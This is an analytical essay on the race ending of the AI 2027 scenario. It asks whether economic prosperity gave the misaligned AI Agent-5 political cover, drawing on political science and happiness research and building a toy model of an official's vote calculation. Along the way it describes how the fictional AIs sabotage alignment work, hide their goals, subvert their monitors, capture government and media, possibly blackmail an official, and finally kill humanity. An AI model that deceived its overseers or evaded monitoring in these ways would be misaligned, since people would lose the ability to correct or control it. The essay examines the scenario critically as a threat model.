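# Prosperity as political cover for Agent-5 in the race ending of AI 2027

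## The race ending: from a hostile public to a contented one

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. In the race ending, one of the story's two endings, the leading American AI company keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. That AI designs a successor, Agent-5, which is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to the American government and comes to run much of the economy. The economy grows rapidly, new medicines arrive every week, and a public that had hated AI becomes happy with it. Agent-5's successor kills everyone in 2030.

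In the race ending of AI 2027, Americans are angry about AI for most of 2027 and contented from 2028 on. In the contented years, hardly anyone in office asks hard questions about Agent-5, the AI advising them. This pattern suggests that prosperity gave Agent-5 political cover, meaning that officials could fail to question it without political consequences, but it is not clear whether AI 2027 makes that claim.

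### The authors, the method and the date

Five people wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025): Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style. They say they started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and comments from more than 100 people.

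The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending. They promised policy proposals in later work, and in July 2026 the group published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten presented in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

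The title has caused some confusion about dates. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls after the mode, sometimes well after it, when the forecaster gives real weight to much later dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an early milestone in the story, was 2030. The political side of the story would be much the same if every date were a few years later.

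A more serious caution is that AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. From October 2027 it guesses at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. Every passage about a contented public comes after that point. Its research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but not public opinion. Its account of the public mood is therefore informed guesswork by people whose expertise lies mostly elsewhere.

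### The plot in brief

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the fictional leading American AI company, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to speed up research on the next. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, and from then on fear of losing to China influences nearly every American decision.

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Researchers find signs that it is quietly sabotaging the work meant to keep it honest, and they write a memo. In October a joint committee of company and government representatives hears the case for taking Agent-4 out of use. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of misalignment.

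After the vote to carry on, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company in November 2027. By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to it directly, and almost all of them do so for hours a day. The general public gets access around mid-2028. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and present it to both governments as a way to guarantee a peace deal. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, and by then it has no rival.

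### A hostile public, late 2026 to November 2027

People in the scenario dislike AI from early on. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, but late that year many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 join an anti-AI protest in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3. 25% of Americans approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. The public still thinks of AI as "a Big Tech plot to steal their jobs". But people use it, and one in ten Americans, most of them young, considers an AI a close friend.

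By August the White House understands that the technology is deeply unpopular. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe OpenBrain's net favourability as heading towards −40%. To "placate the public", officials offer job training and more help for the unemployed, and remind people that shares are in "a historic boom". They then turn their whole attention to the arms race. Up to the end of the race branch, this is the only place where AI 2027 says outright that anyone uses economic benefits to quiet people, and it is human officials who do so, about three months before Agent-5 exists.

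In October a whistleblower leaks the safety memo to the *New York Times*. The public learns about Agent-4 from the resulting story, which also says that it is skilled at designing biological weapons and persuading people, and that it can do most white-collar jobs. A "massive backlash" follows, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help amplify. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

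Hardship explains little of this. According to another footnote, AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year and remains well within its historic range. The stock market was booming two months earlier. So the public of October 2027 is furious even though the economy is doing well by the usual measures. This counts against using *AI 2027* as evidence that growth makes people docile, because the scenario's first year of spectacular AI-driven growth did not have that effect.

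The anger also has some effect. The government is nervous about misalignment, jobs and OpenBrain's power, so it creates the Oversight Committee that holds the 6–4 vote. The government then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that much-needed oversight is now in place.

In November, China, three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The American public "mostly supports going to the bargaining table," but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the President nods. AI 2027 mentions no political damage to the President for going against the majority, even though nobody has yet grown contented. It is therefore unclear whether the later prosperity changed anything that officials did.

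### The turn, December 2027

One month later, the mood has changed. The holiday season of 2027 is "a time of incredible optimism". The economy is growing very fast, the political parties are getting on better than they used to, and everyone has impressive new apps. In the next sentence, AI 2027 adds that this was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

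AI 2027 passes very quickly over the story's main turning point in public opinion, the shift from hostility to contentment. The race ending gives no approval figure after the 20% of October, so a reader can't tell how far OpenBrain's standing recovered or among whom. It also describes no event that answered the fears in the leaked memo. By December, the material benefits people have are fast growth and good software. The medicines and the generous treatment of displaced workers have not yet appeared, and ordinary people can use the software products and smaller AIs that Agent-5 designs, but not yet Agent-5 itself.

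AI 2027 does explain why warnings stop working. A few people say that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial and others ignore them. The public remembers earlier alarms about AI-made biological weapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes. None of those disasters came, so people discount the new alarm too. This explanation relies on past false alarms and would work just as well in a stagnant economy.

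### Contentment, 2028 to 2030

By mid-2028 Agent-5 is available to everyone and the economy is changing fast. People are losing their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". Tax revenues grow as quickly as GDP, and on Agent-5's advice, politicians show "an uncharacteristic generosity towards the economically dispossessed". New medications arrive weekly and move through the FDA at record speed. Displaced workers find very well-paid jobs building factories in special economic zones, where the government has waived the usual rules.

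Political disputes continue. There are "lots of arguments about whether and how to share the benefits equitably", but people no longer argue about whether the AI is safe.

The remaining sceptics become "the butt of jokes". Kokotajlo and colleagues sketch a typical exchange in a footnote. The sceptic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (the documents arguing that the AIs are safe) and claims to have found flawed assumptions in them. The other person replies that the cases are pretty convincing, that nothing bad has happened so far, and that the sceptic is refusing to admit a mistake. Many of the doubters soften after long conversations with Agent-5, because it is lovable and wise. Wealth is not given as a reason in either case.

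The luxury arrives in late 2029, after Consensus-1 has replaced Agent-5. Most people either go through the motions of a job or collect "an incredibly luxurious universal basic income". Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, the world is stable and the Dow Jones index has passed one million. Most people who are still frightened or unhappy choose "inconceivably exciting novel hyper-entertainment" over posting angry messages that nobody reads.

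Some of this acceptance is resignation rather than contentment. Everyone in 2029 knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they turned on it. AI 2027 adds that most people would not even resist, because the AIs have captured the political institutions too thoroughly. A person who stays quiet because resistance is hopeless may or may not also be satisfied with life. The 2029 passage describes both resignation and contentment but does not say how common each is.

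By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 wants the land where people live. AI 2027 says this "would have sparked resistance earlier", since the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 gets permission with little trouble, which AI 2027 attributes to the trillions of dollars at stake and "the total capture of government and media". Consensus-1 builds around the remaining humans for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

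### Which AI brings which benefit

Agent-5 brings only some of the benefits in the race ending, though short retellings tend to credit it with all of them. It brings the boom of late 2027 and 2028, the smooth handling of job losses, the generosity to displaced workers (AI 2027 never specifies its form or size) and the weekly medicines. The universal basic income, the cures for most diseases, the end of poverty and the hyper-entertainment appear only under Consensus-1, at least a year and a half after humans, according to AI 2027, had probably lost control. These later benefits may have affected the public mood, but they came too late to help Agent-5 win the trust of officials in December 2027.

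None of the footnotes to the race ending deals with income support, but the slowdown ending has more on it. In that ending, Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers after the leak, similar to the pandemic cheques, while the public mood turns increasingly against AI. The following March, OpenBrain's net approval is still around −20%, and most people want AI to stop. Both parties promise a basic income in May 2028. A peace treaty with China finally brings back optimism in July.

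The passage about people being happy to be replaced appears again, almost word for word, in October 2028 of the slowdown ending, with Agent-5's name changed to that of Safer-4, an AI that has the goals its developers intended. AI 2027 evidently expects any superintelligence involved in government to produce this kind of contentment. A citizen judging by living standards alone could not tell which ending they were living in.

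### What the authors leave unsaid

In the race ending, AI 2027 often describes contented citizens and trusting officials in the same paragraph, but it never says that officials failed to question Agent-5 because voters were satisfied. It gives other reasons for the officials' trust. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and makes sure that none appears. It gives better advice than any human, and officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Each week without a betrayal also adds to everyone's confidence.

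Voters come up once in this connection, in an appendix on persuasion, where Kokotajlo and colleagues list the opposition party, the voters, jobs and China as things people have to worry about besides whether to trust Agent-5. If restless voters and lost jobs keep officials from thinking about Agent-5, then a prosperous and peaceful country ought to leave them more time to think about it, which would weaken prosperity as political cover. I doubt Kokotajlo and colleagues meant to argue that.

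### Kokotajlo on protests and handouts

On 15 May 2025, six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo gave Douthat (2025) a blunter account in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, for the *New York Times*. By then his own guess had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Douthat described a world of booming markets, overflowing tax revenues and steadily disappearing jobs, and asked what people would be doing day to day. Kokotajlo imagined them "protesting because they're upset that they've lost their jobs", after which companies and governments "will buy them off with handouts".

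AI 2027 makes no causal claim this direct after August 2027. In the published story, people are happy to be replaced because the transition goes so well, whereas in the interview they are angry first and the money comes in response. The two accounts are consistent if the protests happen between late 2027 and mid-2028, a period AI 2027 barely describes, but Kokotajlo does not say that they do.

Later in the conversation, Douthat pictured protesters massed outside the special economic zones and asked whether governments would press on anyway because the promised wealth was too alluring. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the authors' guess and added the arms race with China as another reason. He also expected things to look fine to the people in charge because the AIs would no longer show obvious signs of lying, which could reassure officials whatever the public felt.

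In October 2027, the legislators who wanted to stop AI objected to job losses, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The handouts in Kokotajlo's answer might settle the complaint about jobs if they were generous enough. But they don't give anyone a reason to think that the AI is honest, and a person who feared Agent-4 because of the leaked memo could accept the money and still be afraid.

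## The argument that prosperity stops people asking questions

A person who takes the money and stays afraid does not fit the idea that prosperity protected Agent-5. It is easier to see which part of the idea she contradicts if it is written out as an argument:

1. Agent-5 produces large gains, such as fast growth and new medicines.
2. The gains reach most people.
3. The people they reach become content.
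4. Contented people press less for scrutiny of Agent-5.
5. Officials do not question Agent-5 when nobody presses them to.

If all five premises are true, officials in such a boom leave Agent-5 alone. The frightened person who accepts the money is a counterexample to premise 3, because the gains reach her and she is still not content.

This argument is reconstructed from pieces that *AI 2027* contains but never puts together. The scenario assumes the gains, and by 2029 it assumes a luxurious income for nearly everyone who has stopped working, so most of the doubt is about premises 3, 4 and 5. If each of those had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51%. Even if the argument failed, officials might still say nothing for reasons unrelated to prosperity.

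### What the terms mean

Contentment is people's satisfaction with their own lives and with how things are going. It differs from national income, which can double while most people feel no better off.

Scrutiny means active efforts to find out what a powerful actor is doing and to make it answer for its conduct. The second half is close to what Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls accountability. An actor is accountable in this sense when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also face possible consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Publishing information is not enough for Bovens, because perhaps nobody in particular is examining it.

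By this standard, the officials who talk to Agent-5 for hours every day are not scrutinising it, because they go to it for advice and it doesn't have to justify its own conduct to them. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and older AIs still officially monitor it. But the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the monitoring. Consequences were still possible in December 2027, when humans could probably have switched it off if they had tried, but nobody was asking the questions that might have led them to try.

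Acquiescence means not resisting, for whatever reason, including fear, habit or lack of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a view on which a state can be an effective authority without being legitimate, as long as enough people acquiesce in its claim to rule. A quiet population is therefore evidence of acquiescence, but quiet alone doesn't show that people are content.

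Political cover here means conditions in which an official faces no political consequences for failing to question a powerful actor. Political scientists also use the phrase to mean an excuse for an unpopular decision. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) examined nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory and found that leaders were more likely to choose a court or arbitrator over direct negotiation when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition. They argue that a legal ruling makes unpopular concessions easier to justify. Those leaders want an excuse because people at home are watching them closely. An official with contented voters doesn't need one, although Agent-5's safety case would provide it.

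### Other reasons nobody presses the official

Repression, deception and distraction can also protect an official from the consequences of staying silent, so they can produce political cover too. The argument above depends on people's satisfaction providing that protection. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have to change before people spoke up.

Under repression, people want answers but are afraid to demand them. Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014) reports on research by Thomas Shriver, Alison Adams and Chris Messer into communities with polluting industries. The researchers found that elites who fail to prevent a collective challenge can turn to stigma, isolation, economic retribution, threats and violence to silence outspoken residents. If the threats stopped, the complaints should return. The race ending has only traces of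 such repression before the killing starts. People mock the sceptics, and Agent-5 may blackmail an especially stubborn official.

Deceived people are quiet because they believe something false, and accurate information could prompt them to object. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many dictators now rely on deception more than on terror. These dictators convince the public that they are competent, and they censor or co-opt the informed people who might contradict them. Agent-5 conceals its goals throughout the race ending, so the public is deceived there regardless of any effect prosperity has.

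Prosperity can itself help convince people that their leader is competent. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens can't observe their leader's competence directly. They infer it from their living standards, from propaganda and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow a leader they judge incompetent. On this account, a citizen who relaxes during a boom is drawing a conclusion from evidence rather than accepting a bribe.

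People who concluded from the boom that Agent-5 was competent would be right, but the main worry was about its goals. An AI that wanted to help people and an AI that wanted to gain power over them would both have reason to produce a boom, so the boom is weak evidence of which one people have.

A distracted person might object strongly to Agent-5 if she thought about it for an hour, but her attention is on something else. The hyper-entertainment of 2029 could distract miserable people as easily as happy ones.

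Capture is different again because it works on the officials themselves. A captured official stays silent even when voters are furious, and accepts the political damage. Agent-5 trades favours among politicians, and the people who use it come to feel that losing it would be like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. If the public became angry and these officials still asked no questions, their earlier silence probably had little to do with public contentment.

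### Support for results and support for the system

The political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of approval that the phrase "contentment with the government" tends to combine. Specific support is approval of particular leaders and what they deliver. Diffuse support is attachment to the political system, including its institutions and principles. Easton compared diffuse support to a reservoir of goodwill, and it is supposed to survive a run of bad results. After the Watergate scandal, Easton (1975) asked in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. He observed that this small change in wording described a change in attitude that could be traumatic for the system.

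A boom should raise specific support first, because people can see the results. It may also raise diffuse support. Easton cited work by E. N. Muller in which performance was associated with legitimacy, a form of diffuse support.

The two kinds of support could have opposite effects on premise 4. A voter who likes the results has less reason to want an investigation of whoever is producing them. A voter attached to constitutional government might want Congress to investigate even if she likes the results, because she considers oversight its job. But she might also trust Congress so much that she assumes it has already investigated.

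Recent data partly support Easton's distinction. In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) analysed 29 waves of a German panel survey, which questioned the same people repeatedly between October 2016 and October 2024. Their eight measures ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Specific support fluctuated more, as Easton would have expected, but the measures fitted a single scale, which is closer to the continuum from specific to diffuse support that the political scientist Pippa Norris later proposed.

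Menzner and Schweizer also found no evidence that changes in specific support systematically come first. A change in almost any measure tended to predict a later change in the others, in the same direction, and they found only weak evidence of a protective reservoir. If the same pattern held in AI 2027, people pleased with the boom might soon trust their institutions more as well. It is far from certain that it would hold, since Germany had no comparable boom in those years. People who trust their government can also still want an inquiry into its AI.

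### People who are hard to classify

A voter can be delighted with the economy and still want a public inquiry into Agent-5. Her senator has political cover if she would complain about him blocking the inquiry but vote for him anyway. The majority that supported treaty talks with China in November 2027 may have been voters of this kind, since AI 2027 mentions no political consequences for the President for ignoring them. Surveys asking whether people favour an inquiry would not show whether they would change their vote over it.

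Even without general prosperity, unhappy people may stay quiet if they have no means of acting on their discontent. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) returned to the question of his 1980 book, which was why people in a poor American mining region stayed quiet amid glaring inequality when an observer might expect upheaval. He answered that companies' control of land and minerals had shaped local power over a long period. That power kept some issues and voices out of politics, and in its extreme form it led people to accept and even defend an unjust order.

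The political scientist James Scott objected that Gaventa might have overlooked resistance that people were hiding from researchers and elites. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. He notes that about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump in 2016. Someone who studied only presidential elections would have missed two large community groups that, he adds, had grown up in the area over the previous forty years and had fought destructive mining and unequal taxes.

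In AI 2027, the people who are still frightened or unhappy in 2029 have limited options, so they acquiesce without being content. They give officials the same protection as happy voters do. Asking people how they feel would help to tell the two groups apart, but not perfectly, because if Gaventa is right about the extreme cases, some people with very little power will say they are satisfied with arrangements that harm them.

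People can also be content with growth and angry about pollution. Officials may then have political cover for ignoring Agent-5's goals but not for ignoring dirty air, and an inquiry into the air might reveal something about the goals. In early 2030, the polluting robot economy expands with little resistance. Prosperity is one possible reason, and the capture of government and media is another. Residents who are afraid to complain, like those in the research that Discard Studies described, could also be mistaken for contented ones.

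### An official's decision

A small model shows how prosperity could affect an official who cares mainly about re-election. Suppose the official questions Agent-5 when

*p* × *G* + *V* > *C*.

Here *p* is the official's estimate of the chance that questioning will uncover something serious, and *G* is the votes the official would gain by uncovering it. *V* is the votes lost by staying silent, and *C* is the votes lost by asking. *G*, *V* and *C* are in percentage points of the vote at the next election. This is a crude unit, because an official who expected Agent-5's successor to kill everyone would not be thinking about votes.

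Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10% and *G* is 20 points, so the expected benefit of asking is 2 points. Before the boom, the public is hostile to AI, and the official loses 6 points by staying silent. The official loses 5 points by asking, because the company objects and China is close behind. The expected benefit plus the avoided loss comes to 8 points, which is more than 5, so the official asks.

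During the boom, contented voters punish silence less, so *V* falls from 6 to 4. The cost of asking also rises, because a serious investigation might mean pausing Agent-5, which is the source of growth. If the economy grows at 2% a year, stopping growth for three months gives up about half a per cent of output. At 40% a year, it gives up nearly 9%, along with three months of new medicines. Suppose this raises *C* from 5 to 7.

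| Situation | Expected benefit | Votes lost by silence | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 2 | 6 | 5 | Asks (8 > 5) |
| Only the voters change | 2 | 4 | 5 | Asks (6 > 5) |
| Only the cost of asking changes | 2 | 6 | 7 | Asks (8 > 7) |
| Both change | 2 | 4 | 7 | Stays silent (6 < 7) |

With these numbers, the official falls silent only when prosperity both makes silence less damaging and makes interrupting the growth more damaging.

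The official in the last row still loses 4 points by saying nothing, so he does not have political cover in the strict sense. He stays silent because he would lose more by asking. In a bigger boom, with *C* at 12, he would stay silent even if voters became as angry as they were before, and they would have to take more than 10 points from him before he asked. Premise 4 could then be false without changing his choice.

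With full political cover, *V* is zero and the official's decision depends only on how likely he thinks he is to find something serious. If asking would lose him 5 points, as it would have before the boom, he asks only if he puts that chance above 25%. If it would lose him 12, he has to put it above 60%. Agent-5 makes sure that alarming evidence never appears, and each quiet month may lower his estimate, so deception and prosperity reinforce each other here.

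Using a single set of numbers also ignores differences between officials. *G* could be negative for a committee member who voted to keep using Agent-4, because a discovery would expose the mistake. It could be large for an opposition politician who wants to embarrass the government, and in October 2027 the legislators who want to stop AI come especially from the opposition party. A few such people might be enough to start an inquiry even if the public is content, so it may matter a good deal that politics becomes less partisan by December.

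### What would count against each premise

It would count against the claim that AI produces the gains if an economy used advanced AI everywhere and hardly grew faster, or if its growth turned out to have come from something else. If average income soared while the typical household's income stayed flat, the gains would not be reaching most people. AI 2027 mentions that early investors have become trillionaires by late 2029, which could happen whether the gains were shared broadly or narrowly.

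The claim that gains lead to contentment would be doubtful if people became richer and healthier but reported no lasting rise in satisfaction, or if they were pleased with their own lives but still thought the country was going badly.

Comparing satisfied people with dissatisfied ones is not enough to show that contentment makes people press less for scrutiny, because trusting people may be both happier and quieter, whatever their income. Studies of people given money by lottery or in an experiment would provide better evidence. If the recipients became more satisfied but still protested, voted against incumbents and demanded inquiries as much as everyone else, premise 4 would look doubtful.

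Prosecutors, auditors and ambitious legislators who investigate a popular and profitable actor without pressure from voters are evidence against premise 5. Officials who stay silent under heavy public pressure don't refute the premise, because it concerns only officials whom nobody is pressing. But they would suggest that the public's contentment made little difference, since such officials would probably stay silent whether or not the public was content.

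## Whether growth and new cures make people content

Economists have argued for fifty years about premise 3, that people who receive the gains become content. They have mostly argued about growth of a few per cent a year, which is much smaller than Agent-5's boom.

### How big a boom

*AI 2027* calls growth in 2028 "stratospheric". It depicts the growth rate rising by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, over a few years. An economy that used to grow at 2.5% a year would then grow at about 80%.

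Few forecasters expect growth like that in AI 2027. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. If progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected growth of around 4%, and the economists among them expected 3.5%. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050.

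Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulated two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI can also replace workers and researchers, and firms can copy it as needed. The second economy grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average (median 2.6). Sytsma calls this an upper bound, because the model assumes that the AI is safe and that the transition costs little. Growth accelerated sharply in a minority of the simulations. Where AIs made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the second economy's growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045.

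None of this rules out 80% growth from Agent-5, which is far more capable than the AIs the Chicago Fed's respondents had in mind. The figure matters because it affects how well existing research on growth and happiness applies. That research would apply directly to 4% growth, which would resemble the boom after the Second World War, but it would have to be extrapolated to 80%.

### The Easterlin paradox

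In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than their poorer neighbours, yet a country doesn't seem to become happier as everyone in it becomes richer. The modern version, in Easterlin and O'Connor's *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), is that at any one time happiness rises with income, both within countries and between them, but over the long term a country's rate of growth has no significant relationship with the change in its happiness. Happiness here means how people judge their lives as a whole, which is only part of contentment. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives.

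Easterlin had two main explanations. People compare themselves with others, so a pay rise adds little to someone's happiness if their neighbours all get one too. People also adapt, so a few years after moving into a bigger house they judge their lives as if they had always had one.

O'Connor (2026), in a later review also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, reports that Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. India's economy grew rapidly, but its happiness stagnated. Brazil's GDP per person more than doubled, but its happiness rose only modestly. These countries were poor enough that the effect of growth on happiness should have been easy to see, even on the common view that money stops mattering once people reach a comfortable income.

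Critics think the paradox is a mistake. *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) found that people in richer countries were happier, and found no income level beyond which this effect disappeared. Happiness also tended to rise within countries as they grew, and the paper concluded that absolute income matters more than comparison with others. *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019* (Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven) examined 118 series of happiness data from 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years. It found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness and rejected the paradox.

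O'Connor replies that many critics confuse booms with long-term trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so a short series that begins in a slump will make growth appear to bring happiness. Surveys in several formerly communist countries have this problem because they began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. This is a good objection to short series but a weaker one to series that run for decades.

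The dispute has limited relevance to Agent-5 because Easterlin's claim is about periods of ten years or more. He accepted that happiness rises and falls with GDP in the short run. In the race ending, less than three years pass between the optimism of December 2027 and the biological weapons of mid-2030, so people would have little time to get used to the prosperity.

O'Connor reports that, even on the largest estimate in his work with Easterlin, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. That effect is tiny at ordinary growth rates, but a century of the extra growth multiplies income by about 2.7, and an economy growing at 80% a year grows that much in about 20 months. Nobody knows whether the estimate holds at such speeds. If it does, even someone who accepts the Easterlin paradox could expect the boom of 2028 to make people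 noticeably happier.

This assumes that the gains are widely shared and that nobody loses much. O'Connor cites research that found happiness was more likely to rise with growth when inequality was stable or falling and people's trust in one another did not decline. Studies have also found that happiness falls more in a recession than it rises in an equally large expansion. If individuals also react more strongly to their own losses than to their own gains, a boom that makes most people richer but ends their careers could leave many of them feeling worse off.

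In China, rising unemployment and cuts to welfare appear to have cancelled out any happiness that economic growth might have brought. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets do make people happier. Agent-5's advice leads politicians to strengthen the safety net, but full employment is harder to achieve when an AI can do everyone's job.

### Losing a job in a boom

Unemployment makes people unhappy mostly for reasons other than lost pay. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed German men over several years and compared each man's satisfaction with and without a job. When the men were out of work, their satisfaction fell much more than their loss of income could explain. If the same is true of people whom Agent-5 replaces, paying them their old salary would make up for less than half of what they had lost.

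In its policy framework on job displacement, the AI company Anthropic calls financial support necessary but not sufficient and adds that "there is dignity in work". Democracy's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that high GDP doesn't show that workers are doing well, because some of the bleakest predictions for them assume record growth.

But part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from other people expecting you to have a job. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) studied unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied. The researchers think this is because a retired person no longer violates a social norm by not working.

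This gives some support to the later part of the race ending. By late 2029 hardly anyone has a real job, so someone without work would have little reason to feel ashamed. In mid-2028, though, only some people are losing their jobs while their friends and neighbours keep theirs. The shame should be worst then, yet AI 2027 describes people at that time as "happy to be replaced". The well-paid construction jobs in the special economic zones might help, although an accountant who now builds factories under Agent-5's instructions might see the new job as a step down.

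### Waiting for one's turn

People who have gained nothing yet can still be content if they expect to gain soon. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in his 1973 paper *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*. He imagined a driver stuck in a tunnel with two lanes, both jammed and both going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up because he thinks the jam has cleared and he will move soon too. But if his own lane stays stuck, he begins to suspect foul play, and he may eventually be ready to cross the double line and force his way in.

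Hirschman called this the tunnel effect. In his account, people tolerate others' gains for a time because they expect to gain later themselves, but they lose patience if they don't. Rulers can easily be surprised, because people who were patient last year may become furious this year without any new event to provoke them.

The tunnel effect explains well why people in AI 2027 are optimistic in December 2027, before most of the benefits have arrived. People who see the economy taking off might reasonably expect to benefit soon. Many of them do within about six months, which is probably soon enough to keep them patient.

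Hirschman's tunnel effect less easily explains October 2027, when the public is enraged even though the stock market has been booming. His conditions for the effect may account for this. The driver has to believe that the other lane's movement is a sign of his own prospects, and Hirschman thought this belief would be weak if the people getting ahead belonged to a group that others saw as alien or closed to them. An office worker who hears that OpenBrain is worth more than ever because its AI can do her job learns nothing encouraging about her own future. AI 2027 never says what persuaded workers like her, between October and December, that they would share in the gains.

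*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, predicts that people in her position would stay angry. It argues that voters who lose work while the economy grows would be "furious about being shut out" of the boom and might prevent it. In a recession the rich lose money too, but a boom without jobs would visibly enrich a small group while others were laid off. The anger would spread to people who still had jobs, because they would see it happening to neighbours and to their own children. The article predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. It acknowledges that this figure is speculative, because theel­ections it is based on took place when unemployment and growth usually moved in opposite directions.

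### Tunisia and Egypt before 2011

People can become much less satisfied with their lives while their economy grows, as happened in Tunisia and Egypt in the years before the uprisings of 2011. The polling company Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate their present lives highly and expect them to get even better. The share of Egyptians who were thriving fell by more than half between 2005 and 2010, and the share of Tunisians fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010.

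Arampatzi and colleagues (2018) called this pattern "unhappy development" in a paper of that name. They found that the main sources of dissatisfaction across the Arab world on the eve of the uprisings were people's standard of living, poor job prospects and the need for personal connections to get ahead. A young graduate in Tunis could see that the economy was growing but that the good jobs went to people with the right relatives, so he had good reason to think that his own lane, in Hirschman's terms, would never move.

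These cases are evidence against the claim that growth alone makes people content. They are weaker evidence against the race ending as written, in which the state is unusually generous in 2028 and the gains reach nearly everyone by 2029. Egypt would be a much closer parallel if premise 2 failed and most of the money stayed with OpenBrain's investors.

### Happiness and votes for the government

Governments seem to benefit when people are satisfied. In *Happiness and Voting*, Ward (2020) compared four decades of European election results with surveys of life satisfaction. Average satisfaction explained more of the variation in governing parties' vote share than the usual economic indicators did. More satisfied individuals were also more likely to say they would vote for a governing party, and the pattern held when Ward followed the same people over time.

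Ward's results make premise 3 more important to the argument, because they suggest that a government can't rely on growth alone. If the economy doubled but people felt no better, politicians might get less credit than they would expect from the GDP figures. The officials who had let Agent-5 run things would probably gain votes if people did feel better, but Ward's study doesn't show whether satisfied voters also stop wanting investigations.

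### New medicines

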